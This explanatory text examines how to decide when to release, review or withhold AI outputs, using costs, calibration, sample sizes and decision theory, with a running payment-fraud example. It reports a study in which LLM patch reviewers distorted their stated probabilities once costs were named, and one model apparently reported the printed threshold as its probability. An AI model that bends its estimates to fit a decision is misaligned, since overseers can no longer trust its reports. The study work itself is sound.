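Stating the costs can also make p less accurate. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four models to review 720 patches (proposed software changes). For each of 360 reported problems, one patch had passed an automatic test and one had failed. The reviewing model saw the patch and a warning or all-clear from a second model, then estimated the probability that the patch would fail and decided whether to accept or reject it.

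In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one carried the same penalty. In the other, accepting a bad patch carried ten times the penalty of rejecting a good one, and the prompt stated the resulting rule that any patch with at least a 9.1% chance of failing should be rejected. In the notation used here, G = 1 and L = 10, so a patch must have a probability of passing above 10/11 to be accepted. Both versions gave the same evidence about the patch, so the estimated probability of passing should not have changed.

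On 400 patches held back for testing, it changed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. The table also shows the loss per problem at the 10:1 costs. Rejecting both patches loses 1 because one of them was good.

| Reviewing model | Average change in stated probability | Loss from the model's own decisions | Loss when code applies the 10:1 rule to probabilities from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
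| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 points | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 13.6 points | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 16.9 points | 2.48 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | 15.3 points | 3.74 | 1.08 |

Some of this change is noise, since the models also gave different probabilities when Kudum and colleagues repeated the same prompt. In a smaller test, DeepSeek's probabilities changed by 15.4 points when they repeated the prompt and by 17.4 points when they changed the costs, a difference too small to be sure of. For the other three models, changing the costs added 4 to 7 points to the variation from repetition.

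More worryingly, in a subset of matched cases, three of the models gave failure probabilities that averaged 7 to 10 points *lower* when the penalty for a bad acceptance rose, which made them more likely to accept. Grok's average hardly changed.

All four models did worse than rejecting everything. GPT-5.5's loss of 3.74 means that it accepted at least 27% of the bad patches, because rejecting every good patch would add only 1 unit to the loss. Yet 97% of its decisions were consistent with applying the correct threshold to its stated probabilities, so the main problem was the probabilities themselves. When the prompt asked only for probabilities, GPT-5.5 gave the most accurate ones of the four, so choosing a reviewer by that accuracy alone would have meant choosing the model with the highest loss.

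Mistral's answers suggest one way the costs can affect the probability. For some of the tests, Kudum and colleagues set the warning or all-clear themselves instead of using the second model's. In 37 of the 80 such cases with an all-clear, the probability Mistral reported was exactly the threshold printed in the 10:1 prompt. It never gave that number in the matched equal-cost cases. When a 20:1 prompt printed a different threshold, Mistral reported the new number in 18 of 40 cases. Each time it rejected the patch, as the prompt required when the two numbers were equal. Kudum and colleagues could not tell whether Mistral copied the number or decided to reject and then wrote a probability to match.

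### Applying the costs in code

The remedy is to ask the model for a probability without mentioning costs, and have ordinary code compare it with the threshold. Kudum and colleagues built such a controller. It combined the reviewing model's probability with a score from the second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, using weights fitted on 160 separate problems. When both mistakes cost the same, it accepted 58% to 68% of the patches, depending on the reviewing model, and lost 0.69 to 0.85 per problem, less than it would have lost by rejecting everything.

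At 10:1, the controller accepted no patches. That avoided the large losses in the table, but it did no better than a rule that rejects every patch unread. The probabilities didn't distinguish well enough between patches that would pass and patches that would fail. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), so lower is better. Giving every patch 50% would score 0.25. The four reviewing models scored 0.222 to 0.250, and the best combination with the second model scored 0.220. Estimates barely more accurate than a constant 50% will rarely show that a patch is 91% likely to pass.

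The result also depends on the mix of patches. Half of these were bad by design, so the evidence for a patch had to raise its odds of being good from even to more than 10 to 1. If 95% of a company's patches were good, the odds would be 19 to 1 before anyone checked a patch. The controller also had no human reviewer. A reviewer who checked patches as accurately and cheaply as the clerk checks invoices would be worth using whenever a patch was between 62% and 97% likely to pass.

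Code is also better than the models at combining evidence. In another test, Kudum and colleagues told the reviewing model how reliable a warning was. If warnings are right 80% of the time for good and bad patches alike, a warning should multiply the odds of failure by 4. Across four models and three levels of reliability, probabilities that code calculated this way were more accurate than the models' own revised probabilities in 11 of 12 comparisons.

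Applying the right threshold in code can't alone correct a bad probability estimate. When Wang and colleagues did this with the confidence stated by the ten models they tested, every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam improved. But with penalties of 10 or more, all ten still scored below zero, worse than a model that always abstains, which would score exactly zero. Their confidence was so inflated that many wrong answers cleared even a high threshold.

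Designers can recalibrate a model's estimates on cases with known answers, and can train a separate model to better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Terven and colleagues did both with Qwen3-14B on trivia questions. They asked the model whether its own answer was true and recalibrated the result on 500 questions. They also trained a separate selector to judge the same answers, using 8,000 labelled examples. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector let the system answer 30.9% of questions instead of 20.2%, while the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

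Most of the extra answers came at the higher threshold, where the recalibrated estimates released only two of 2,000 answers and the selector released about a fifth. Of the answers the selector released there, 11% were wrong. Fitting the recalibration to the same 8,000 examples didn't help, so the improvement came from better separation of right and wrong answers rather than from more labels.

Calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. On another question set, NQ-Open, 34% of the answers that Terven and colleagues' selector released at 0.85 were wrong, although answering was worthwhile only if at most 15% were. Moon found a similar problem when calibrating on one set of trivia questions and testing on another, but swapping the two sets made the system too cautious instead. A company that calibrates its controller on payments to long-standing suppliers shouldn't assume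 that the same probabilities hold for payments to new suppliers.

Training a model to make the whole decision itself has been less reliable. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered at least as many because the threshold is easier to meet. Training on four thresholds corrected this, and the model answered 64% at 0.3 and 27% at 0.5. But when asked to reply in only a few words, both versions answered over 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from 5% or less.

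Terven and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model based on the results of its answers. The improvements varied too much between runs to be conclusive. They point out one difficulty with the method, which compares several replies to the same question. If none of the replies is an abstention, a higher threshold lowers every reward equally. The differences between the rewards stay the same, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from that question.

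### When there are few labelled cases

A controller that chooses its action case by case needs enough labelled cases to show that its estimates are useful. Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds of controller with different data needs. The simplest always takes the same action, a coarse one sorts cases into a few groups and picks one action for each group, and the most detailed uses an estimate for each case.

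Their formula for the number of labelled cases that a case-by-case controller needs is

n = 2α(1 − α) ln(2/δ) / (qβ²).

Here α is the probability that the estimate ranks a right answer above a wrong one, and β is the margin by which α exceeds the value at which using the estimate breaks even. The controller diverts a share q of cases from the usual action, and δ is the accepted chance that a test on the labelled cases will wrongly show an improvement or a loss. Because β is squared, halving it means four times as many cases are needed.

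Jiang and colleagues calculated this number with q = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, then measured each controller's average loss on cases not used to fit it. The loss combines penalties for wrong answers, for the harm they might do and for each action taken.

| Test | Labelled cases | Cases needed | Loss, same action always | Loss, coarse groups | Loss, case by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic problems) | 203 | 1,898 | 0.7520 | **0.7195** | 0.7546 |
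| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 920 | 23 | 1.0000 | 0.9093 | **0.8970** |
| A-OKVQA (questions about images) | 1,145 | 45 | 0.4138 | 0.3902 | **0.3805** |
| SMS-Spam (text messages) | 1,114 | none suffices | **0.0590** | **0.0590** | 0.0591 |

On FOLIO, the case-by-case controller had about a ninth of the data it needed and did slightly worse than always taking the same action. Sorting the cases into six coarse groups instead reduced the loss. The case-by-case controller performed best on both image tests, where the signal was much stronger and there were plenty of cases. For text messages, another action would have been better than the usual one in fewer than 1% of cases, so no controller could improve much on always taking the usual action.

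Only FOLIO had too few cases by this formula, so it is the only direct evidence that a coarse rule can perform better for this reason. Jiang and colleagues divided the same 203 problems in different ways, and the coarse rule's advantage was several times larger than the resulting variation in losses. A new set of problems might still give a different result. The formula is for a simpler two-action controller, and they use it as a guide for the four-action controllers in the test.

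An accounts department would have far too few labelled cases near the top of the review window. Release beats review only if fewer than 0.28% of transfers are wrong. To be 95% confident that a group of transfers meets that limit, the company would need about 1,080 labelled transfers from the group, none of them fraudulent. With 3,000 labelled transfers it could test two broad groups, such as payments to known accounts and payments to changed ones, but it couldn't check separately whether probabilities of 0.996 and 0.998 are accurate. Even if only 0.2% of a group were fraudulent, a run of 1,080 transfers would contain no fraud only about 12% of the time. Sending that group to the clerk until the company has more evidence would lose only 0.07 units per transfer.

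## What happens when a wrong release could be catastrophic?

At L = 100, the company needs about 1,080 labelled transfers without a fraud before it can safely release a group of payments unchecked. But some errors cost far more than one invoice. If a wrong transfer gave a thief access to the company's account, the company might lose $100,000 or $10 million. L is measured in units of $10, so it would rise to 10,000 or 1,000,000, while the discount, the fee and the clerk's accuracy would stay the same.

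When p is this close to 1, it is easier to compare error probabilities, 1 − p. Release stops beating review when the error probability rises above

(c + fG)/(dL + fG),

and review stops beating abstaining when it rises above

[(1 − f)G − c]/[(1 − f)G + (1 − d)L].

| L | Release is best below | Abstaining is best above | Ratio of the two limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 14.6 | 24.7 |
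| 10,000 | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 1,335 | 27.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 3.6 million | 1 in 133,000 | 27.0 |

Once L is large, multiplying it by 100 divides both limits by about 100, so both approach zero while their ratio approaches 27. For a transfer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, release is worth 0.90 and review 0.74 at L = 100, so the company should pay without checking. At L = 10,000, release is worth −9.0 and review −0.25, so the company should withhold the transfer, because an imperfect reviewer doesn't reduce the risk enough.

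A clerk who missed nothing would be worth using up to an error probability of 79%, however large L was. With a second clerk who caught nine in ten of the frauds the first one missed, abstaining at L = 1,000,000 would be best only if the error probability were above 1 in 19,500, even after paying the second clerk's fee and losing more discounts to false alarms. But if both clerks check account numbers against the same supplier records, a thief who has altered those records will fool them both.

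Aircraft engineers have tried a similar remedy, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote on the output. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three versions that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Showing by experiment that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is safe.

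### Counting clean trials

If the error probability is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)^n. The 95% upper bound on e is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. After 300 operations without one, a surgeon can rule out only rates above 1%.

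| L | Clean trials to justify release | Clean trials to justify review over abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,080 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 108,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.8 million | 400,000 |

At 1,000 payments a day, 10.8 million trials would take nearly 30 years. A single fraud in that time would raise the requirement to about 17 million trials. Even a controller with half the permitted error probability has a 78% chance of making at least one error in the first 10.8 million.

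These figures use a 95% bound, but the expected-utility formula uses a best estimate of p. If the company starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, its estimate after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), and 3.6 million trials are enough at L = 1,000,000. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates, requires only 1.8 million. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such standard assumptions can give conflicting advice and that cautious upper bounds can backfire in decision calculations. It recommends starting from what is known about the risk. Good background knowledge could greatly reduce the number of trials, but the case for release would then depend partly on that knowledge as well as on testing.

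Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for a single failure would be 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster computers now let engineers simulate far more tests, but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that judges the results is correct. The company can also misjudge results, because it counts an undiscovered fraud as a clean trial. If it never discovers half of the frauds, it needs twice as many clean trials.

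### Dependent trials and changed conditions

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Lonkar warns that invoices made from one supplier's template may not be independent, and that treating them as independent understates the uncertainty. In the worst case, 10.8 million payments to 3,000 suppliers count as only 3,000 independent trials, which would put the upper bound at 1 in 1,000.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which the probability of a failure straight after another failure is λ. When failures are rare, the number of clean trials needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9, the company would need 108 million trials instead of 10.8 million. With λ = 1, every trial has the same result as the first, so a million clean trials provide no more evidence than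 one.

Their example is the safety system of the Sizewell B nuclear power plant, which had a target of at most one failure per 10,000 demands. They suppose that an assessor sees a 5% chance that failures cluster, and calculate the lowest confidence that the system meets the target consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As clean tests accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean record eventually suggests that the tests are too easy or the checker is broken more than it suggests that the system is safe. This is a worst case, and Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that the problem is much smaller if the assessor thinks the software may have no faults at all.

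Conditions can also change after testing. A test record usually counts single attempts, whereas a fraudster can keep trying and learn from each rejection. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse a dangerous task with four stages, where an AI agent failed all ten test attempts at each stage. They can be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the task stays below 1% over at least 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but over only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more successful in deployment than in testing, which the tests can't show.

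If a company repairs its controller after each error and restarts the count, an unsafe version has many chances to pass by luck. If 14 unsafe versions each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem with a bound that stays valid however often a developer checks it before deciding to stop. The bound covers only kinds of failure not yet seen, since the developer can fix or plan for the known kinds. The paper also extends the bound to cases where the test tasks come in different proportions from the real ones. Adjusting for proportions can't help with a type of transfer that the tests left out.

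Testers can estimate how often a language model fails in rare ways with fewer samples if they steer the sampling towards those failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift sampling towards partly written outputs that look more likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. An event with a probability of 1 in 3.6 million might consist of six steps, each with a probability of about 1 in 12, which take far fewer samples to estimate. But these methods measure how often a model fails on a given set of inputs, and can't be used to predict how often fraudsters will send it the worst ones. The second paper also notes that deliberate attacks can make rare failures much more common.

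### The chance that the estimate is wrong

Any estimate that doesn't come from counting depends on an argument, which may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for a catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

A safety analysis gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but the analysis has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the analysis's estimate.

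At L = 1,000,000, the possibility that an analysis is flawed can change the company's decision. Suppose a transfer has a 1-in-10-million chance of being wrong if the analysis is sound, which is low enough to release it, but a 1-in-1,000 chance if the analysis is flawed.

| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Error probability | Release | Review | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 million | 0.90 | 0.74 | Release |
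| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 910,000 | −0.10 | 0.64 | Review |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 99,000 | −9.1 | −0.26 | Abstain |

Refining the analysis until it gave an error probability of one in a trillion would not change the best action in either of the last two rows, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possible flaw. A second, independent analysis would help more. If each analysis has a 1-in-100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. This brings the error probability down to about 1 in 5 million, which is just low enough for release. The calculation holds only if the two analyses don't share a weakness, such as relying on the same supplier records.

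Ord and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence on how often careful analyses are flawed. The first is an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The second is a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Many of these mistakes would not change a conclusion, so 11% is too high as an estimate of serious flaws. Still, a claim that the flaw rate is well below 1 in 1,000 would need its own evidence.

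Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that a collider in New York would turn the Earth into "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the analysis took the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion, so the original conclusion still held.

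Doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but when the estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. Transfers are different because the known danger, paying a thief, comes only from releasing them.

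### If the loss is infinite

A designer who thinks no gain could ever justify some outcome might set L to infinity. Release then has an expected utility of minus infinity if there is any chance of error, and so does review unless the clerk is perfect. Expected utility therefore can't rank release and review, even though the clerk stops nine wrong outputs in ten. It also can't distinguish an error probability of one half from one in a trillion.

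Abstaining still has a utility of 0, so it is better than releasing or reviewing. But if the payment keeps a hospital's power connected, withholding it also has some chance of causing a disaster. All three actions then have an expected utility of minus infinity, so we can't use expected utility to choose among them.

The *continuity axiom*, one of the assumptions behind expected utility, rules out such values. If outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, the axiom requires that a gamble between A and C be better than B at some nonzero chance of C, and worse than B at some chance of C below 1. If A is a right payment, B a withheld one, and C the catastrophe, then some nonzero chance of catastrophe must be small enough to accept for the sake of $10. If releasing and abstaining are equally good at probability p, L is Gp/(1 − p), which is finite. A person who refuses the gamble at every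 p below 1 has no finite L.

The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* points out that on a harsh reading of the axiom, anyone who prefers green socks to red must give up some small chance of immortality to get them. According to the post, it isn't irrational to refuse. On the other hand, people who say that nothing is worth dying for still drive to the shops for small purchases, despite some risk of death, so they don't behave as if L were infinite.

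One way to rank actions that could cause infinite losses is to choose the one with the lowest chance of disaster and consider ordinary gains only to break ties. This would put review above release. But nearly every action has some remote chance of disaster, and those chances are almost never exactly equal. Ordinary gains would therefore hardly ever matter, and the controller would give up any benefit to reduce the chance of disaster by one in a trillion.

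Some versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act before a danger is proved, have the same difficulty. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) describes a "super-strong" version that bans an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Read literally, this requires 100% proof, a higher standard than a criminal court uses. Kaivanto connects such requirements with "protected values", which people refuse to trade against anything else, in violation of the continuity axiom. Under the weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures", which allows regulators to weigh one loss against another.

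Very large finite losses are a milder problem. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a bigger possible disaster deserves attention at a lower probability. It considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, someone can block almost anything by claiming that the disaster would be big enough. It replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That reply doesn't help a company whose manager can stop any payment by claiming a large enough L. The manager should have to justify the size of the loss as carefully as its probability.

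### Rules that give extra weight to disasters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists risk aversion and infinite value among four major challenges to expected utility. Several alternative rules respond to the challenge from risk aversion. We can compare them on one transfer with L = 100 and p = 0.998, where release has a higher expected utility (0.80) than review (0.73).

A *hard cap* forbids any action whose chance of delivering a wrong output is above a fixed limit. Under a cap of 1 in 1,000, the company can't release this transfer, which has a 1-in-500 chance of being wrong, but it can send the transfer to the clerk, who reduces the chance of a wrong payment to 1 in 5,000. Lonkar argues for caps on critical errors because averages can hide them. A document reader that gets every minor field right and every account number wrong can have a higher average score than one that is fairly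 good at both. A cap is also easy to audit because nobody has to agree on L.

However, a cap needs a second rule. Cho and Sun (2026) point out in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* that a controller can satisfy a cap by always abstaining. They study systems that revise an output until an automatic check approves it. If a bad output has a 1% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, it has a 63% chance of passing at least one of 100 checks. Their controller therefore compares each score with those of earlier failures that scored well, and releases an output only when the combined evidence from all rounds is strong enough.

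Designers also have to decide whether the cap applies to each decision or to all decisions over a period. At 1,000 payments a day, a limit of one in a million per payment allows a 31% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) make the same point about language models, which are used so widely that failures never seen in testing are likely to occur after deployment.

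A *tail penalty* multiplies the average result in the worst cases by a weight and adds it to the expected utility. In the worst 1% of cases, release loses 19.2 units on average and review loses 2.2. A weight of 0.5% on this average is enough to make review the better choice, and a weight above a third makes abstaining better still. Unlike a cap, this rule accounts for how bad the disaster is. It is most useful when a company applies it to a whole year's results, because a company that can survive one $10 million loss may not survive two.

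Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, proposes *risk-weighted expected utility*, which adds an attitude to risk to the usual probabilities and utilities. As *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains, the ordinary expected utility of an action can be built up in steps. Start with its worst outcome, then add each improvement multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. For release, this gives −100 + 0.998 × 101 = 0.80, as before. Buchak's theory applies a function to those chances first. A cautious person might square them, which gives

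- Release: −100 + 0.998² × 101 = 0.60
- Review: −100.2 + 0.9998² × 100 + 0.9481² × 1 = 0.66

Review is now better. Buchak's case for the theory, in a summary of *Risk and Rationality*, is that a rational person may care about features of an action as a whole, such as its worst possible result, as well as each separate outcome.

When the only options are to release or abstain, both of these rules give the same advice as expected utility with a larger L. With L = 100, squaring the chances is equivalent to raising L to about 200, and adding a penalty on the worst 1%, with a weight of 1, is equivalent to raising it to about 5,100. If estimates of the loss differ by a factor of ten, resolving that difference matters more than deciding whether to square the chances.

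### Whether L should already include the extra weight

Defenders of expected utility reply that L should have included everything that matters from the start, such as the lost jobs and unpaid suppliers if the company goes bankrupt. A designer who has done this and then adds a tail penalty for the same reasons counts those harms twice.

A larger L can't reproduce every cautious preference. In the Allais paradox, people first choose between a certain OK result and a gamble with an 89% chance of OK, a 10% chance of good and a 1% chance of bad. Many take the certain result. They then choose between an 11% chance of OK and a 10% chance of good, with a bad result otherwise, and many take the chance of good. Within each choice, both options share an 89% chance of the same result, which is OK in the first choice and bad in the second. The two choices are otherwise identical. No fixed utilities for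 good, OK and bad can produce both preferences, but risk-weighted utility can.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses to preferences that conflict with expected utility: rejecting expected utility, calling the preferences irrational, or describing the outcomes differently. Buchak chooses the first. Under the third, a bad result is worse after someone turns down a guaranteed acceptable one than when nothing was guaranteed, perhaps because of regret, so the two cases need different utilities. Defenders of expected utility have argued that new descriptions can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. But if designers can redescribe outcomes freely after seeing what people choose, expected utility no longer rules anything out.

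The better argument for a cap on wrong deliveries is that the company may have L, d or p wrong. Regret is a weak reason for a controller to change L, and the company can include bankruptcy in L directly. Suppose the company calculates with L = 100 when a wrong transfer really loses 10,000. It will release transfers that have a 1-in-500 chance of error, expecting to gain 0.80 units on each but actually losing 19 on average. A cap of 1 in 10,000 on wrong deliveries would stop both release and review of these transfers, whatever value of L the company had entered. If L really is 100, however, the cap makes the company give up an expected 0.80 units on each transfer.

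## Can there fail to be a single best action?

If the company has one probability for each output and measures every outcome on one scale with finite utilities, then releasing, reviewing and abstaining each have an expected utility, and one of the three is always the highest. This can fail when losses are infinite, as the previous section showed. Ordinary uncertainty doesn't prevent it, so a controller that knows very little about a transfer still has a best action given its evidence.

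Two actions can share the highest value, however. In the running example, this happens only at p = 68/73 (0.9315), where review ties with abstaining, and at p = 1796/1801 (0.9972), where review ties with release. Release also ties with abstaining at 0.9901, but review is better than both there unless the fee is $8.42 or more. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example with six bets on a coin. Two bets tie for best when the probability of heads is 2/5, another pair ties at 2/3, and at every other probability one bet is best. Tied actions have the same expected gain, so if that is all that matters, the controller only needs to find one of them.

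If p has a continuous distribution, the probability of an exact tie is zero, but rounding makes ties common. If the threshold is 0.75 and a model rounds its confidence to the nearest five percentage points, every output with a confidence between 72.5% and 77.5% is treated as a tie. In the running example, the thresholds 68/73 and 1796/1801 are not round decimals, so a rounded p never equals them. With a perfect blocking clerk, however, release ties with review at 0.998, and a controller that rounds to three decimal places may report that number often. Its choice then matters little, because the unrounded p lies between 0.9975 and 0.9985, where the wrong choice loses at most 0.05 units, or 50 cents.

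A tie-breaking rule may use any consideration that the utilities don't already include. A coin toss will do, because any mixture of tied actions has the same expected utility, but a fixed rule is easier to audit. A designer might favor review because the clerk's verdict helps to label another case, or abstaining because the company can still pay tomorrow. Strictly, if a label has any value to the company, that value belongs in the utilities, and the actions were not tied in the first place. The size of the possible loss is a bad tie-breaker because L already includes it.

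### When the company knows only the order of the outcomes

Suppose the managers can rank the outcomes but can't say how far apart they are. From best to worst, the outcomes are a right payment released, a right payment delivered after review, a payment withheld, a payment blocked after review, a wrong payment released, and a wrong payment that the clerk approved. Any six numbers in descending order fit this ranking. In the table, p = 0.95, G = 1 and c = 0.2 are fixed, and only L varies.

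| L | Release | Review | Abstain | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | Release |
| 100 | −4.05 | 0.20 | 0 | Review |
| 1,000 | −49.05 | −4.30 | 0 | Abstain |

All three rows rank the six outcomes in the same order, so the ranking and the probability together don't determine the best action. A better estimate of p wouldn't help either. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, release is best if L is small enough, and abstaining is best if L is large enough and the clerk sometimes misses a fraud. To make review best, set L to pG/(1 − p), which is 19 at p = 0.95. Release then ties with abstaining at 0, and review is worth

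pG(d − f) − c,

or 0.81 − c. This is positive for a small enough fee, provided that d is greater than f. If d is no greater than f, the clerk lets through at least as large a share of the losses as of the gains. Review is then worse than release whenever release has a positive expected utility, and worse than abstaining otherwise, whatever numbers the managers choose.

A ranking of the outcomes is sometimes enough to choose between actions. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, compare two gambles on a fair coin. One pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the other pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first pays less on tails, but its equally likely prizes are $4 and $2, while the second's are $3 and $1. The first *stochastically dominates* the second, which means that for every outcome it is at least as likely to produce something at least that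 good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. Anyone who prefers more money should choose the first, whatever each extra dollar is worth to them.

None of the controller's three actions dominates another in this way. Only release can produce the best outcome, only abstaining is certain to avoid a wrong payment, and review is less likely than release to lead to a wrong payment but always incurs a fee. But the ranking can settle a choice between two clerks. If they charge the same fee and block the same share of genuine payments, the company should use the one who catches more frauds, whatever the value of L.

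### When harm, delay and money have no common scale

The managers may be unable to rank all the outcomes. Suppose a wrong payment also gives the fraudster a supplier's customer list, and withholding a genuine payment delays the wages of the supplier's staff. The managers agree about the money, but they can't agree on a dollar value for the other two harms. They would accept any figure from $0 to $10,000 for an exposed list and from $0 to $50 for a delay.

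Standard expected utility theory excludes this situation by assuming *completeness*: of any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory without this assumption. One of its theorems was false as stated, but Aumann's 1964 correction showed that it holds under stronger conditions, for example if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) uses a set of utility functions instead of one. The main theorem in a 2002 draft with the same title is that any preferences satisfying the other standard axioms correspond to such a set, and one option is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If the functions disagree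 about which option is better, the person neither prefers one nor is indifferent.

To apply this to the transfer, write x for the cost of a delay and h for the cost of an exposure, both in units of $10. G becomes 1 + x and L becomes 100 + h. At p = 0.95, the expected utilities are

- Release: 0.95(1 + x) − 0.05(100 + h)
- Review: 0.9025(1 + x) − 0.005(100 + h) − 0.2
- Abstain: 0

Review beats release at every price the managers would accept, and would do so even if a delay cost $890. They can therefore rule out release without settling their disagreement. Review beats abstaining only if

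h < 40.5 + 180.5x.

Review is better if a delay costs $50 and an exposure costs nothing, but abstaining is better if an exposure costs $10,000 and a delay costs nothing. Both actions are *undominated*, meaning no other action is at least as good under every function in the set and better under some.

A finite menu always has at least one undominated action. If every action had a better one, the controller could keep switching to better actions. Because the menu is finite, it would eventually return to an action it had already left, which would make that action better than itself, and that is impossible.

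Aumann looked for a single utility function that agrees with every preference a person does have. Manolo points out that maximizing such a function finds one undominated action, while using the full set of functions finds all of them. A designer who enters $20 for a delay and $2,000 for an exposure will get a clear instruction to review. Reviewing is permissible, but the calculation hides the fact that the managers never agreed on those amounts.

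People who can't compare two outcomes may still be able to compare two actions. In an example from Francis and Gustafsson, one option is a sure job offer with $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation. The other is a coin toss between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. Someone might have no preference between the sure offer and either of the other two jobs. But the coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so a person who values every extra dollar the same, and every extra day the same, should take the sure offer because it has more of both.

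Comparing actions one state at a time can be a mistake. Francis and Gustafsson show that actions can be ranked in a cycle if one action counts as better than another whenever it gives a preferred outcome in at least one state and a less preferred outcome in none. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and that outcome A+ is slightly better than A, while B is incomparable with both.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
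|---|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B | A |
| Y | A | A+ | B |
| Z | B | A | A+ |

X is better than Y in state 1 and incomparable with it in the other two states, so the rule ranks X above Y. In the same way, it ranks Y above Z because of state 2, and Z above X because of state 3. Each gamble is therefore ranked below another, so the controller has no undominated action. Using the set of utility functions avoids this problem, because all three gambles give equal chances of A+, A and B and so have the same expected utility under every function in the set.

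### Does a choice reveal a trade-off?

The company has to do something with the transfer even if its managers haven't decided how to trade exposures against delays. Compared with abstaining, review delivers a genuine payment on time in 9,025 cases out of 10,000 and a fraudulent one in 50 of them, a ratio of 180.5 to 1. If the company withholds the transfer, it acts as though one exposure is at least as bad as 180.5 delays plus $405, and if it sends the transfer to the clerk, it acts as though the exposure is no worse than that. On this view, the managers have a trade-off even if they don't admit it, and it would be better to choose one openly than to let the software set it by accident.

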